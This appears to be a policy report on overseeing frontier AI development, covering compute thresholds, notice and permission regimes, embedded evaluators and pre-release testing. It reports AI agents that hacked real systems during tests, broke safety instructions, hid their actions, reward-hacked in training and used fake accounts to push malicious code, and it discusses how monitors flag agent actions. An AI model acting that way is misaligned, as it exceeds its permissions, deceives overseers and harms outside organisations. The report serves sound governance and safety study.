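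A duty to explain an incident before restarting would probably have done more than a duty only to report it. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule for the most severe alerts, under which responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI set this rule for itself, so it can relax it.

Not everyone agrees that the incident calls for new kinds of oversight. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) regard it as a failure of corporate oversight. They criticise the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, set up by the UN General Assembly, for treating the incident mainly as a problem with the model and neglecting corporate liability. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel accepts that OpenAI overlooked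 basic cybersecurity, but it is more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

OpenAI's findings support both sides, since the isolation was weak and a training run that contributed to the research model had rewarded agents for cheating in complicated ways. Ordinary security duties and the threat of lawsuits would help a great deal if Tucker and colleagues are right, but if the panel is right, those measures may work less well as agents get better at finding ways around them.

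### Internal use that no outsider sees

An accident like July's leaves a victim who can complain, but a company that uses a flawed model for its own research may harm nobody outside for a long time. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and their colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, worried about companies using AI to automate AI research. They argued that such a company could lose control of its systems, or gain enormous power, before the public noticed any change.

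That was largely a forecast in 2025, but Anthropic now estimates that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means roughly that the model did most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into categories. Claude then studied how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. A model grading its own contribution is not ideal evidence, but the rise over six months is so steep that moderate errors in the ratings would not change the overall trend.

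It is harder to say how much this speeds up the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, the median estimate among 130 of its research staff was that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI. But according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that research was significantly faster and that it did not yet believe it was twice as fast. The lowest of these numbers is probably the best guide to how soon the next model will arrive, since writing code is only one part of building it.

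People supervise only a small part of this work directly. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automated monitor blocked about 0.002% of them, or at least 20,000. A second monitor reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which the 50 or so most urgent go to a human. That may well be a sensible way to use scarce reviewers, but nobody outside the company can currently tell whether the monitors pick the right transcripts.

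A test before release would miss most of this. By then the model may have produced some of its successor's code or training data, and testers would see only the finished product. The July incident raises the same problem. OpenAI never planned to release the research model, but the terms METR worked under did not let it investigate whether that model might have contributed indirectly to public ones.

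To close this gap, a check would have to come before internal use begins, with further checks as the company gives the model more freedom. Companies constantly update their internal models and use them for safety research, so requiring a regulator's approval for every version would slow down both, perhaps considerably. Checking only when a model gains important new capabilities or permissions would cause less delay, but it would let through a dangerous change that the company thought was minor.

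### Releases that cannot be undone

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that meaningful control over an irreversible decision is possible only before it is made. Publishing a model's weights is the standard example in AI.

Suppose a model has a hidden flaw that causes $100 million of harm a month and takes three months to discover after release. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can then withdraw it, limiting the total harm to $300 million. If the developer has published the weights, people might keep using copies for five years, causing $6 billion of harm.

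Suppose an extra test before release would catch the flaw half the time, but the delay would cost the public $50 million in lost benefits. For the model on the company's servers, the test prevents an expected $15 million of harm (10% × 50% × $300 million), so it isn't worth the delay. For the open model, it prevents an expected $300 million of harm, so it is. The case for testing first can therefore be much stronger for open weights, even if the two models are identical.

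This assumes that people could not get the same capability elsewhere. If an equally dangerous model is already available to download, withholding a second one prevents little harm. A delay also postpones the benefits of open weights, such as letting independent researchers study a model without asking its developer.

The safeguards on an open model also offer little protection. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), cites experiments in which researchers stripped a model's safety training with a few examples, for as little as $200. So a test of an open model needs to measure what it can do with its safeguards removed. Just before release is a good time for this test, because the developer can still decide not to publish the model.

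It does nothing about theft, though. The same essay points out that when testers discover a model is dangerous, it already exists inside the company, and somebody could steal or leak it even if the company decides not to release it. It cites the unintended spread of Meta's LLaMA model as a precedent. Security therefore has to be good from early in training. After the July incident, OpenAI encrypted its research model and cut off its researchers' access to it. This was prudent, but its agents had already spent days inside the company's network.

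### Depending on what developers disclose

The public waited five weeks for most of the details after OpenAI admitted its role in the hack. Other AI executives pressed for more, but OpenAI gave no date for its technical report and its president avoided journalists' questions, according to Fortune (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that, at the end of July, the victim had published far more than OpenAI. Some of the delay was reasonable, since OpenAI was still investigating, but other developers were running similar tests at the time and could have used the information.

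Rosenbacke and colleagues report that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which its models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. So at least one major developer discovered its own accidents because a competitor had disclosed one. Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during tests. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* concludes more generally that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern.

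METR's investigation was a big improvement on a company's own account, but it shows how much outside investigators depend on the company's permission. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine, and the two agreed on seven questions, which did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and limited how many passages of the agents' raw reasoning METR could quote. The researchers could not run the main model themselves.

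Access also affected the findings. METR first worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After METR pointed out the sample's limits, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search, and METR substantially revised its report. METR praises OpenAI for being forthcoming and says the report discloses any removal of material important to its conclusions. But METR also says that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. Air accident investigators don't have that worry, because airlines must let them in.

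Earlier oversight would close this gap only if it came with a legal right to see records and question staff. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, so a regulator could not fit one into the last few days before a launch. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to have outside evaluators work inside it throughout development, which would let them understand the systems before anything went wrong.

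An outsider with perfect information may still have no power to act on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that outsiders at most laboratories can ask questions, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

### Speed

Anthropic calculates that the length of software tasks models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. Its best model managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. California sued OpenAI just under four months after the company disclosed the hack, which is fast for a lawsuit. At the rate Anthropic calculates, models could handle tasks about twice as long by the time the state filed its complaint, and winning a judgment would take longer still.

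The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) reports the UN panel's view that AI is advancing faster than governments can regulate it. This is also a problem for rules that apply before release, especially those that name particular tests. Models went from single-digit scores on SWE-bench, a standard test of software engineering, to nearly solving it in two years. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce published research, they went from about 20% to nearly full marks in fifteen months. A law that used either test to identify advanced models would soon have classified almost every new model as advanced.

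Earlier oversight can put an overseer in place before a new model appears. The law could set a general duty and leave a regulator to update the tests, so a new danger would not need a new statute. The regulator could also pause a risky experiment in days, while a court would need months. This only works if checking keeps up with building. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that each company publish how long it takes to build a system and how long to check one. They present this as a first step that a company could take alone, but publishing these times would not by itself stop anyone from skipping the checks.

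Three METR researchers could not read over a thousand enormous transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and might have deliberately misled the researchers without their noticing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. If that happens, overseers will have to rely on AI far more than METR did, and will need some way of knowing when to trust it.

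### What would remain open

People can still misuse a model that has passed every check. Defenders and attackers can both use a model that finds flaws in software, so criminals could benefit from one that a regulator approved for good reasons. METR thought that GPT-5.6 Sol's normal cybersecurity filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions in July. Approval is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave for someone who has got around its filters, and the developer has to keep watching for misuse after release.

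Any national scheme would have trouble covering foreign developers. A country can refuse to let an unchecked foreign model be sold to its citizens, but it can't inspect how a company abroad uses that model internally, and it would struggle to stop people downloading the weights. Two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, according to The Next Web, so an agreement between them would cover most frontier development.

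These checks would also mostly miss slow social harms, such as dependence on chatbots or the loss of skills that people stop practising, because a model may be obsolete before anyone finishes a long study of its users.

| Gap | Would a test just before release close it? | What would address it | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm before release | No | Isolation and monitoring during training and testing, and a duty to explain warning signs before restarting | Warnings that neither the company nor the overseer understands in time |
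| Unseen internal use | No | A check before internal use begins, then regular reports that outsiders can verify | Dangerous changes between checks, and internal use by foreign developers |
| Irreversible release | Largely, if testers first remove the safeguards | A decision before the weights are published, and protection against theft from early in training | Misuse of approved models, flaws found later, and open models from abroad |
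| Dependence on disclosure | Only for the finished model | A legal right to see records and question staff throughout development | Incidents that the developer itself never notices |
| Speed | Partly, if the tests are up to date | A standing overseer that can update tests and pause risky work | Slow social harms, and models that develop faster than anyone can check them |

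## Deciding which models are covered and getting notice before training

An overseer can check a model during training only if it knows about the training, and a developer will report the training only if the developer knows that the rules apply. This depends on a coverage threshold, the test that decides which models or companies a rule covers. Thousands of people train AI models, and very few of those models could cause a disaster, so covering all of them would waste a lot of effort. Lawmakers need to base the threshold on something a developer can measure before training, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

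### Four coverage tests

The most common test of whether a model is covered is training compute. The EU's AI Act places a general-purpose model in its strictest class, models with "systemic risk", if training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, unless the developer can show that the model doesn't belong there. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. The test is easy to apply because a developer can estimate training compute from its chip budget. Belfield (2024) adds in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that only a few companies can afford the largest runs, and only once or twice a year, so the test doesn't burden smaller developers.

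Compute is only a rough guide to danger, though. A small model trained on certain biological data may be more dangerous than a huge weather model. A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations using an eighth of the compute, and the new model would fall below California's threshold. If the biggest companies keep using more compute, the same threshold will also cover many models that are far less capable than the best ones.

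Measured capability is closer than compute to what lawmakers care about. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities, with no fixed compute threshold, and notes that the boundary shifts with the tools and permissions a model has. This definition is sensible, but a company planning a training run couldn't use it to tell whether to notify anyone. Good tests also cost far more than an estimate of compute, and a model can do badly on them because the testers didn't know how to elicit its best performance.

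Lawmakers who use capability to decide which models are covered must also choose between a fixed threshold and a moving one. The AI Act uses a moving one, which a model meets if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A new model in 2027 might therefore fall outside the definition even if it were as capable as the best models of 2025 and just as useful to someone making a weapon.

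Company size is easier to check. California and New York apply most of their duties only to developers whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. This exempts start-ups, but also a new company that has raised $5 billion and has no sales. A spending test would cover that company. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, according to the California Assembly. However, $100 million buys more compute as chips get cheaper, and accountants would have to decide which experiments count towards the cost of a model.

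Officials can also designate models one at a time. The European Commission can put a model in the systemic-risk class on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Designation can cover a small, dangerous model that the numerical tests miss, but officials must first find the model and build a case that will survive a challenge. The duties begin only when the Commission informs the developer, which may be long after training. Developers also can't plan around a designation before it is made.

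The EU combines these approaches, which seems better than relying on any one of them. Compute gives an early warning, the developer can argue with evidence that its model is less capable than the best ones, and designation deals with the exceptions.

The right threshold depends on what developers must do when they cross it. Suppose a low threshold covers 100 harmless models a year. Requiring a notice that costs $20,000 to prepare for each model would waste $2 million a year, while making developers wait for permission would waste $2 billion if each delay cost $20 million. A government could sensibly require notice at 10²⁵ FLOP and permission only at a much higher threshold.

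### Estimating training compute

For a standard language model, a developer can use a simple formula:

**C ≈ 6ND**

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and parts of words) in the training text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

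Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. Training it on another 5 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold.

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Above 10²⁵ (EU)? | Above 10²⁶ (California and New York)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No |
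| 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | No |
| 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | Yes |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also allow developers to estimate training compute from their hardware. Developers multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. For example, 20,000 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40% of it, perform 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that rate, a training run would cross the EU's threshold in about two weeks and California's in nearly five months. An inspector who knew how many chips a company had could use this method to check its figures.

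The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. A developer that estimates 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith might therefore end up using 1.17 × 10²⁵. It must monitor its compute during training and notify the Commission if the total will exceed the threshold.

### What the formula misses

The formula describes training on a fixed body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model must first generate many attempts at each task, which also takes compute. California and New York explicitly count reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. The Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private training data that the developer later throws away.

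That could easily matter for the smallest model in the table, which is only 10²⁴ FLOP below the EU's threshold. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so having the model write 5 trillion tokens of practice answers would take 2 × (100 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to reach the threshold. The formula can also overestimate compute, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token.

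Neither the formula nor any of these laws counts the compute a model uses to answer questions. A model given more time to reason may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. Qiao and colleagues attribute significant recent gains to this kind of compute and to post-training. Customers can often increase the compute used for answering after release, so no threshold based on training could account for it, and testers have to allow for it instead.

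Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a bigger loophole. Suppose a developer trains a 20-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, 1 trillion of them generated by the 500-billion-parameter model in the table. Training the small model takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and generating the 1 trillion tokens takes 10²⁴, for a total of 2.2 × 10²⁴. That is well below every threshold, because the Commission leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. The small model may still pick up many of the stronger model's abilities.

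An early version of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, counted models distilled from a frontier model as frontier models, but the final act doesn't. That rule would have closed the loophole, but it might also have covered many harmless models, since distillation is a common way to make a model cheaper to run.

Retraining someone else's model poses a similar problem. California's definition of a frontier developer depends on how much compute the developer itself has used or intends to use. Someone who downloads a frontier model and uses little compute to remove its safeguards probably falls outside the definition.

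Spreading training over many sites doesn't reduce the total compute, and the Commission's guidelines say to add up the compute when a developer merges separately trained models. But it makes the training harder to find. Belfield's proposals assume that frontier training needs enormous, visible data centres, and Belfield accepts that the proposals would be much less compelling if distributed training improved. If volunteers trained a model together over the internet, there might be no company to send the notice.

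Developers have little reason to exploit these gaps while coverage mostly means writing and publishing documents. If coverage meant waiting months for permission, they would have much more reason to do so, and heavier duties would therefore need a more careful test of which models are covered.

### What the law requires now

| | Before training | Before or during internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
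| EU | Notice within two weeks of knowing that training will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP | Continuous assessment and reduction of risk, from the start of the main training run | A fuller risk assessment before key decisions, technical documentation and a public summary of the training data |
| California, SB 53 | No notice of the run | A published safety framework that covers internal use, and regular summaries of its risks to the state | A public report, no later than the day of release |
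| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A statement identifying the company, but no notice of the run | Much the same as California | Much the same as California |

Of the three, only the EU requires a developer to give notice of a particular training run. The notice can be very short, but it must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explain how the developer reached the estimate. A developer that contests the classification must provide much more, including actual or forecast test results. It can't win the challenge by promising good safeguards, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the challenge.

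The AI Act mainly covers models intended for the European market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on sale. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it may have had no duty to give notice of it. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post.

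Developers that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice write a Safety and Security Framework, which must name who is responsible for managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides this responsibility into overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the work is effective. Developers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A single person responsible for the risk might have connected the message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May with the events of July.

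*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers a developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to train using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but the developer doesn't have to tell anyone that it has started. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring safety governance before training began.

A large developer in California must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models from theft and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. If a company chose a long enough schedule, it could use a model internally for months before the state received anything about it.

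The report at release includes summaries of the developer's risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement. Smaller frontier developers only need to give basic facts, such as the languages a model supports and its intended uses. Developers can publish the report on the day of release, so it gives officials no time to object.

New York's law closely follows California's. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. It also needs the regulator's agreement to use a different schedule for its internal-use summaries.

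The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so filing it is not like getting a licence to train. The developer renews it every two years or when the details change, and doesn't have to mention a new training run. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company it applies to. The act also lets the regulator consider further reporting requirements, which is more promising because the regulator could perhaps use this power to require notice of training runs without a new law.

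In both states, developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* requires developers to describe and justify what they removed, as far as they safely can, and to keep the full version for five years.

California's Department of Technology must recommend any needed changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The legislature would have to pass any changes.

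### From notice to permission

Belfield describes how a duty to give notice could gradually become an approval regime. At first, developers would only tell the government about large training runs they were planning. Later they would also submit a risk assessment covering the capabilities and dangers they expected, their protections against theft and their plans for testing. The assessment could be a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear plant operators prepare. Independent experts could review it.

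Finally, a developer would need the regulator's permission for each large training run, as companies already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. If the regulator wasn't convinced that the risks were low enough, the run would not go ahead.

Belfield argues that sharing a risk assessment would add little work, because companies already plan these training runs carefully. This argument is convincing for a requirement to give notice and fairly convincing for a requirement to share a risk assessment, but a requirement to get permission would also make developers wait. If a developer had 100,000 chips costing $2 an hour each and no other use for them, a 30-day wait would cost $144 million.

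The wait could still be worthwhile, because refusing permission to train a dangerous model also prevents its theft and internal use, and a test before release would come too late to do that. But the regulator would be judging a forecast. Developers can often predict a new model's overall performance from smaller ones, but particular abilities may still surprise them. They may also be wrong about their own training. One of the runs that contributed to OpenAI's research model rewarded agents for cheating, and OpenAI would have been unlikely to mention this flaw in an application for permission because it hadn't noticed it.

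A regulator might therefore do better to grant permission in stages. It could let a run begin under agreed security, then require test results at set points before the developer continued. Belfield also envisages independent evaluations throughout training. Granting permission in stages would mean the regulator didn't have to decide everything before training, when it knows least, but it would need staff who could assess the results quickly enough to avoid delaying the run.

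### Making a notice useful

A regulator first needs a way to check whether notices are accurate and whether anyone has failed to send one. Belfield suggests that large data centres could give auditors detailed but anonymised reports on how their chips are used. In one technique, the auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't reply in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work it is doing, which protects the company's secrets. Governments could also deny advanced chips to developers that won't take part.

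The regulator also needs the power to ask questions and act on the answers. The European Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order a developer to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release and fine a company for refusing to provide information. Even a very short notice is therefore useful, because the Commission can follow it up.

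The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after these powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties.

Staffing may be the tighter limit. The EU's new enforcement team has 38 people, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study in which Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Few companies train models this large, so 38 people can read the notices, but they would struggle to examine every model closely and also investigate incidents.

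Notice also has to arrive early enough. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example would cross the EU's threshold in about two weeks, and a developer has the same two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that it will cross. If the developer made its estimate on the day training began, the notice could legally arrive just as the run passed the threshold. Requiring notice at least 30 days before a run starts would avoid this. The regulator could use that time to find out who at the company can stop the run and what would make them do so, and to agree with the company on when outside testers will first see the model.

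## Inspecting and testing a model before release

Once an overseer has been notified that a model is coming, somebody still has to find out whether it is dangerous. The developer does most of this work. Outsiders can run their own tests, repeat some of the developer's, or check the argument that the developer bases on the results. How useful their work is depends heavily on what they and the developer agree before testing begins.

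### Agreeing access

The least demanding arrangement is remote access for a few days. The evaluator sends the model requests over the internet and reads the replies, and the developer reveals few secrets. The evaluator can learn this way whether the model refuses dangerous requests, but not whether training rewarded it for cheating or whether anyone at the company reads the alerts from its monitoring system. To learn those things, the evaluator needs training records, earlier versions of the model, its raw written reasoning and staff to question, which in practice means working on site for weeks or months.

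Evaluators also need to see the model early enough. Until recently they often got only the final version, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo objects that a flawed model may already have done damage inside the company by then, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures and controls as much as on the model. An evaluator who finds a serious fault three days before a launch is also asking the company to cancel it, and will probably need much stronger evidence than one who finds the fault three months before.

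Developers want confidentiality in return, for some good reasons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions commercial secrets, such as details of training and computing power, and information that could help malicious actors. Evaluators' agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI therefore let the developer remove non-public information from a report before it is published. Anthropic also accepts that evaluators need to be independent and shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate, but even evaluators without shares depend on the developer to invite them back.

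When an evaluator's agreement is weak, the final report often lists questions the evaluator could not answer. A report without such a list isn't necessarily better, because the agreement may have forbidden the evaluator to include one.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with lasting access to a developer, much like an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to admitting such evaluators as the first step of a wider plan to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that they check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning whether models reliably do what their developers intend. They would examine training processes as well as finished models. Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside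 a bank's employees. Unlike bank supervisors, who have legal powers, Anthropic's evaluators are there by invitation.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's team had started work. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, says that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the METR team's risk analysis. It also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

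Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a similar pledge on 12 September, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, recounts. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed.
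- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company.

Three of the arrangements give an idea of how much the terms vary:

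| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| What the developer can keep out of a report | Non-public information | Confidential information, and anything learned from staff that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models |

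Critics soon pointed out that OpenAI's terms fall well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This makes it harder for the team to hear about problems that managers don't know of or would rather not discuss.

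OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* agrees with the critics about the present terms, calling Transluce's access "not comparable" to an employee's, but says Transluce expects a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027.

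The ban on publishing anything about internal-only models seems the most serious restriction. If Transluce found that another internal-only model behaved like the one behind most of July's attack on Hugging Face, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full findings, but not the public. Still, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI let these groups in voluntarily.

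### Government testers

Governments test unreleased models too. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, opened in 2023. AISI says it studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025) lists the institute's main subjects as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. AISI also worked with Anthropic to test pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. It simulated the work of a research assistant inside an AI company to see whether the models would sabotage safety research.

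The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads the government's unclassified testing of capabilities that could threaten national security, such as cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and develops testing methods. Both organizations can use government knowledge about weapons and hostile states, which a private evaluator would struggle to obtain.

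Britain's AISI relies on developers to share their models, and because most of the leading developers are American, it also relies on the US government. The Trump administration had asked companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models before release. On 11 October 2026 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed this and would let them share models again, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Before the reversal, a request from another government had been enough to cut off AISI's early access.

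### Choosing which risks to test

Evaluators can't test everything, so they have to choose what to test. Ordinary safety management starts with a product's intended use, then adds the misuse its maker can foresee. This is difficult for a general-purpose model, and Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their AI systems.

Evaluators can choose tests by subject, as AISI mostly does, or they can start from the developer's claims about its model and try to disprove them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends testing the developer's claims when the worry is that a model might covertly undermine its developer. Testing claims makes the purpose of each test clear. But a developer that makes only modest claims gives evaluators little to disprove, so they still need their own list of things to test.

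The easiest way to spot tests that cover the wrong risks is to compare them with the model's actual work. If a company lets a model launch its own training runs, for example, a hundred tests of whether it will help a stranger build a weapon would be almost no evidence that it is safe in that job.

### Running the tests

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do at its best, so testers often switch off its safeguards, give it useful tools and allow many attempts. Success proves that the model has the ability, but failure is more ambiguous because better tools or instructions might have helped.

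Behaviour evaluations measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. The tester gives the model an opportunity to misbehave, such as a forbidden shortcut or a chance to spoil a safety experiment, and counts how often the model takes it. One clear failure proves that the model sometimes misbehaves, but good behaviour can have several explanations. Failures are also hard to count. UK AISI uses an automated monitor to find cheating in its tests and treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

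The tests can also do harm. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with safeguards off and internet access on, which was AISI's standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

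The four incidents that Anthropic found in its own records, all in tests built by the same outside partner, had a simpler cause. Anthropic reports that a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet, although Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access.

The UK's AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes AISI made before resuming them: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of test design. OpenAI's tests in July lacked much the same precautions.

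### What a clean result proves

Nine of the 43 runs failed. If the runs were independent, the true failure rate in that exercise was probably between 11% and 35%. Any rate in that range is far too high, so the result is easy to interpret, but showing that a model is safe takes many more trials.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any value of p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The borderline case is:

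**(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%**

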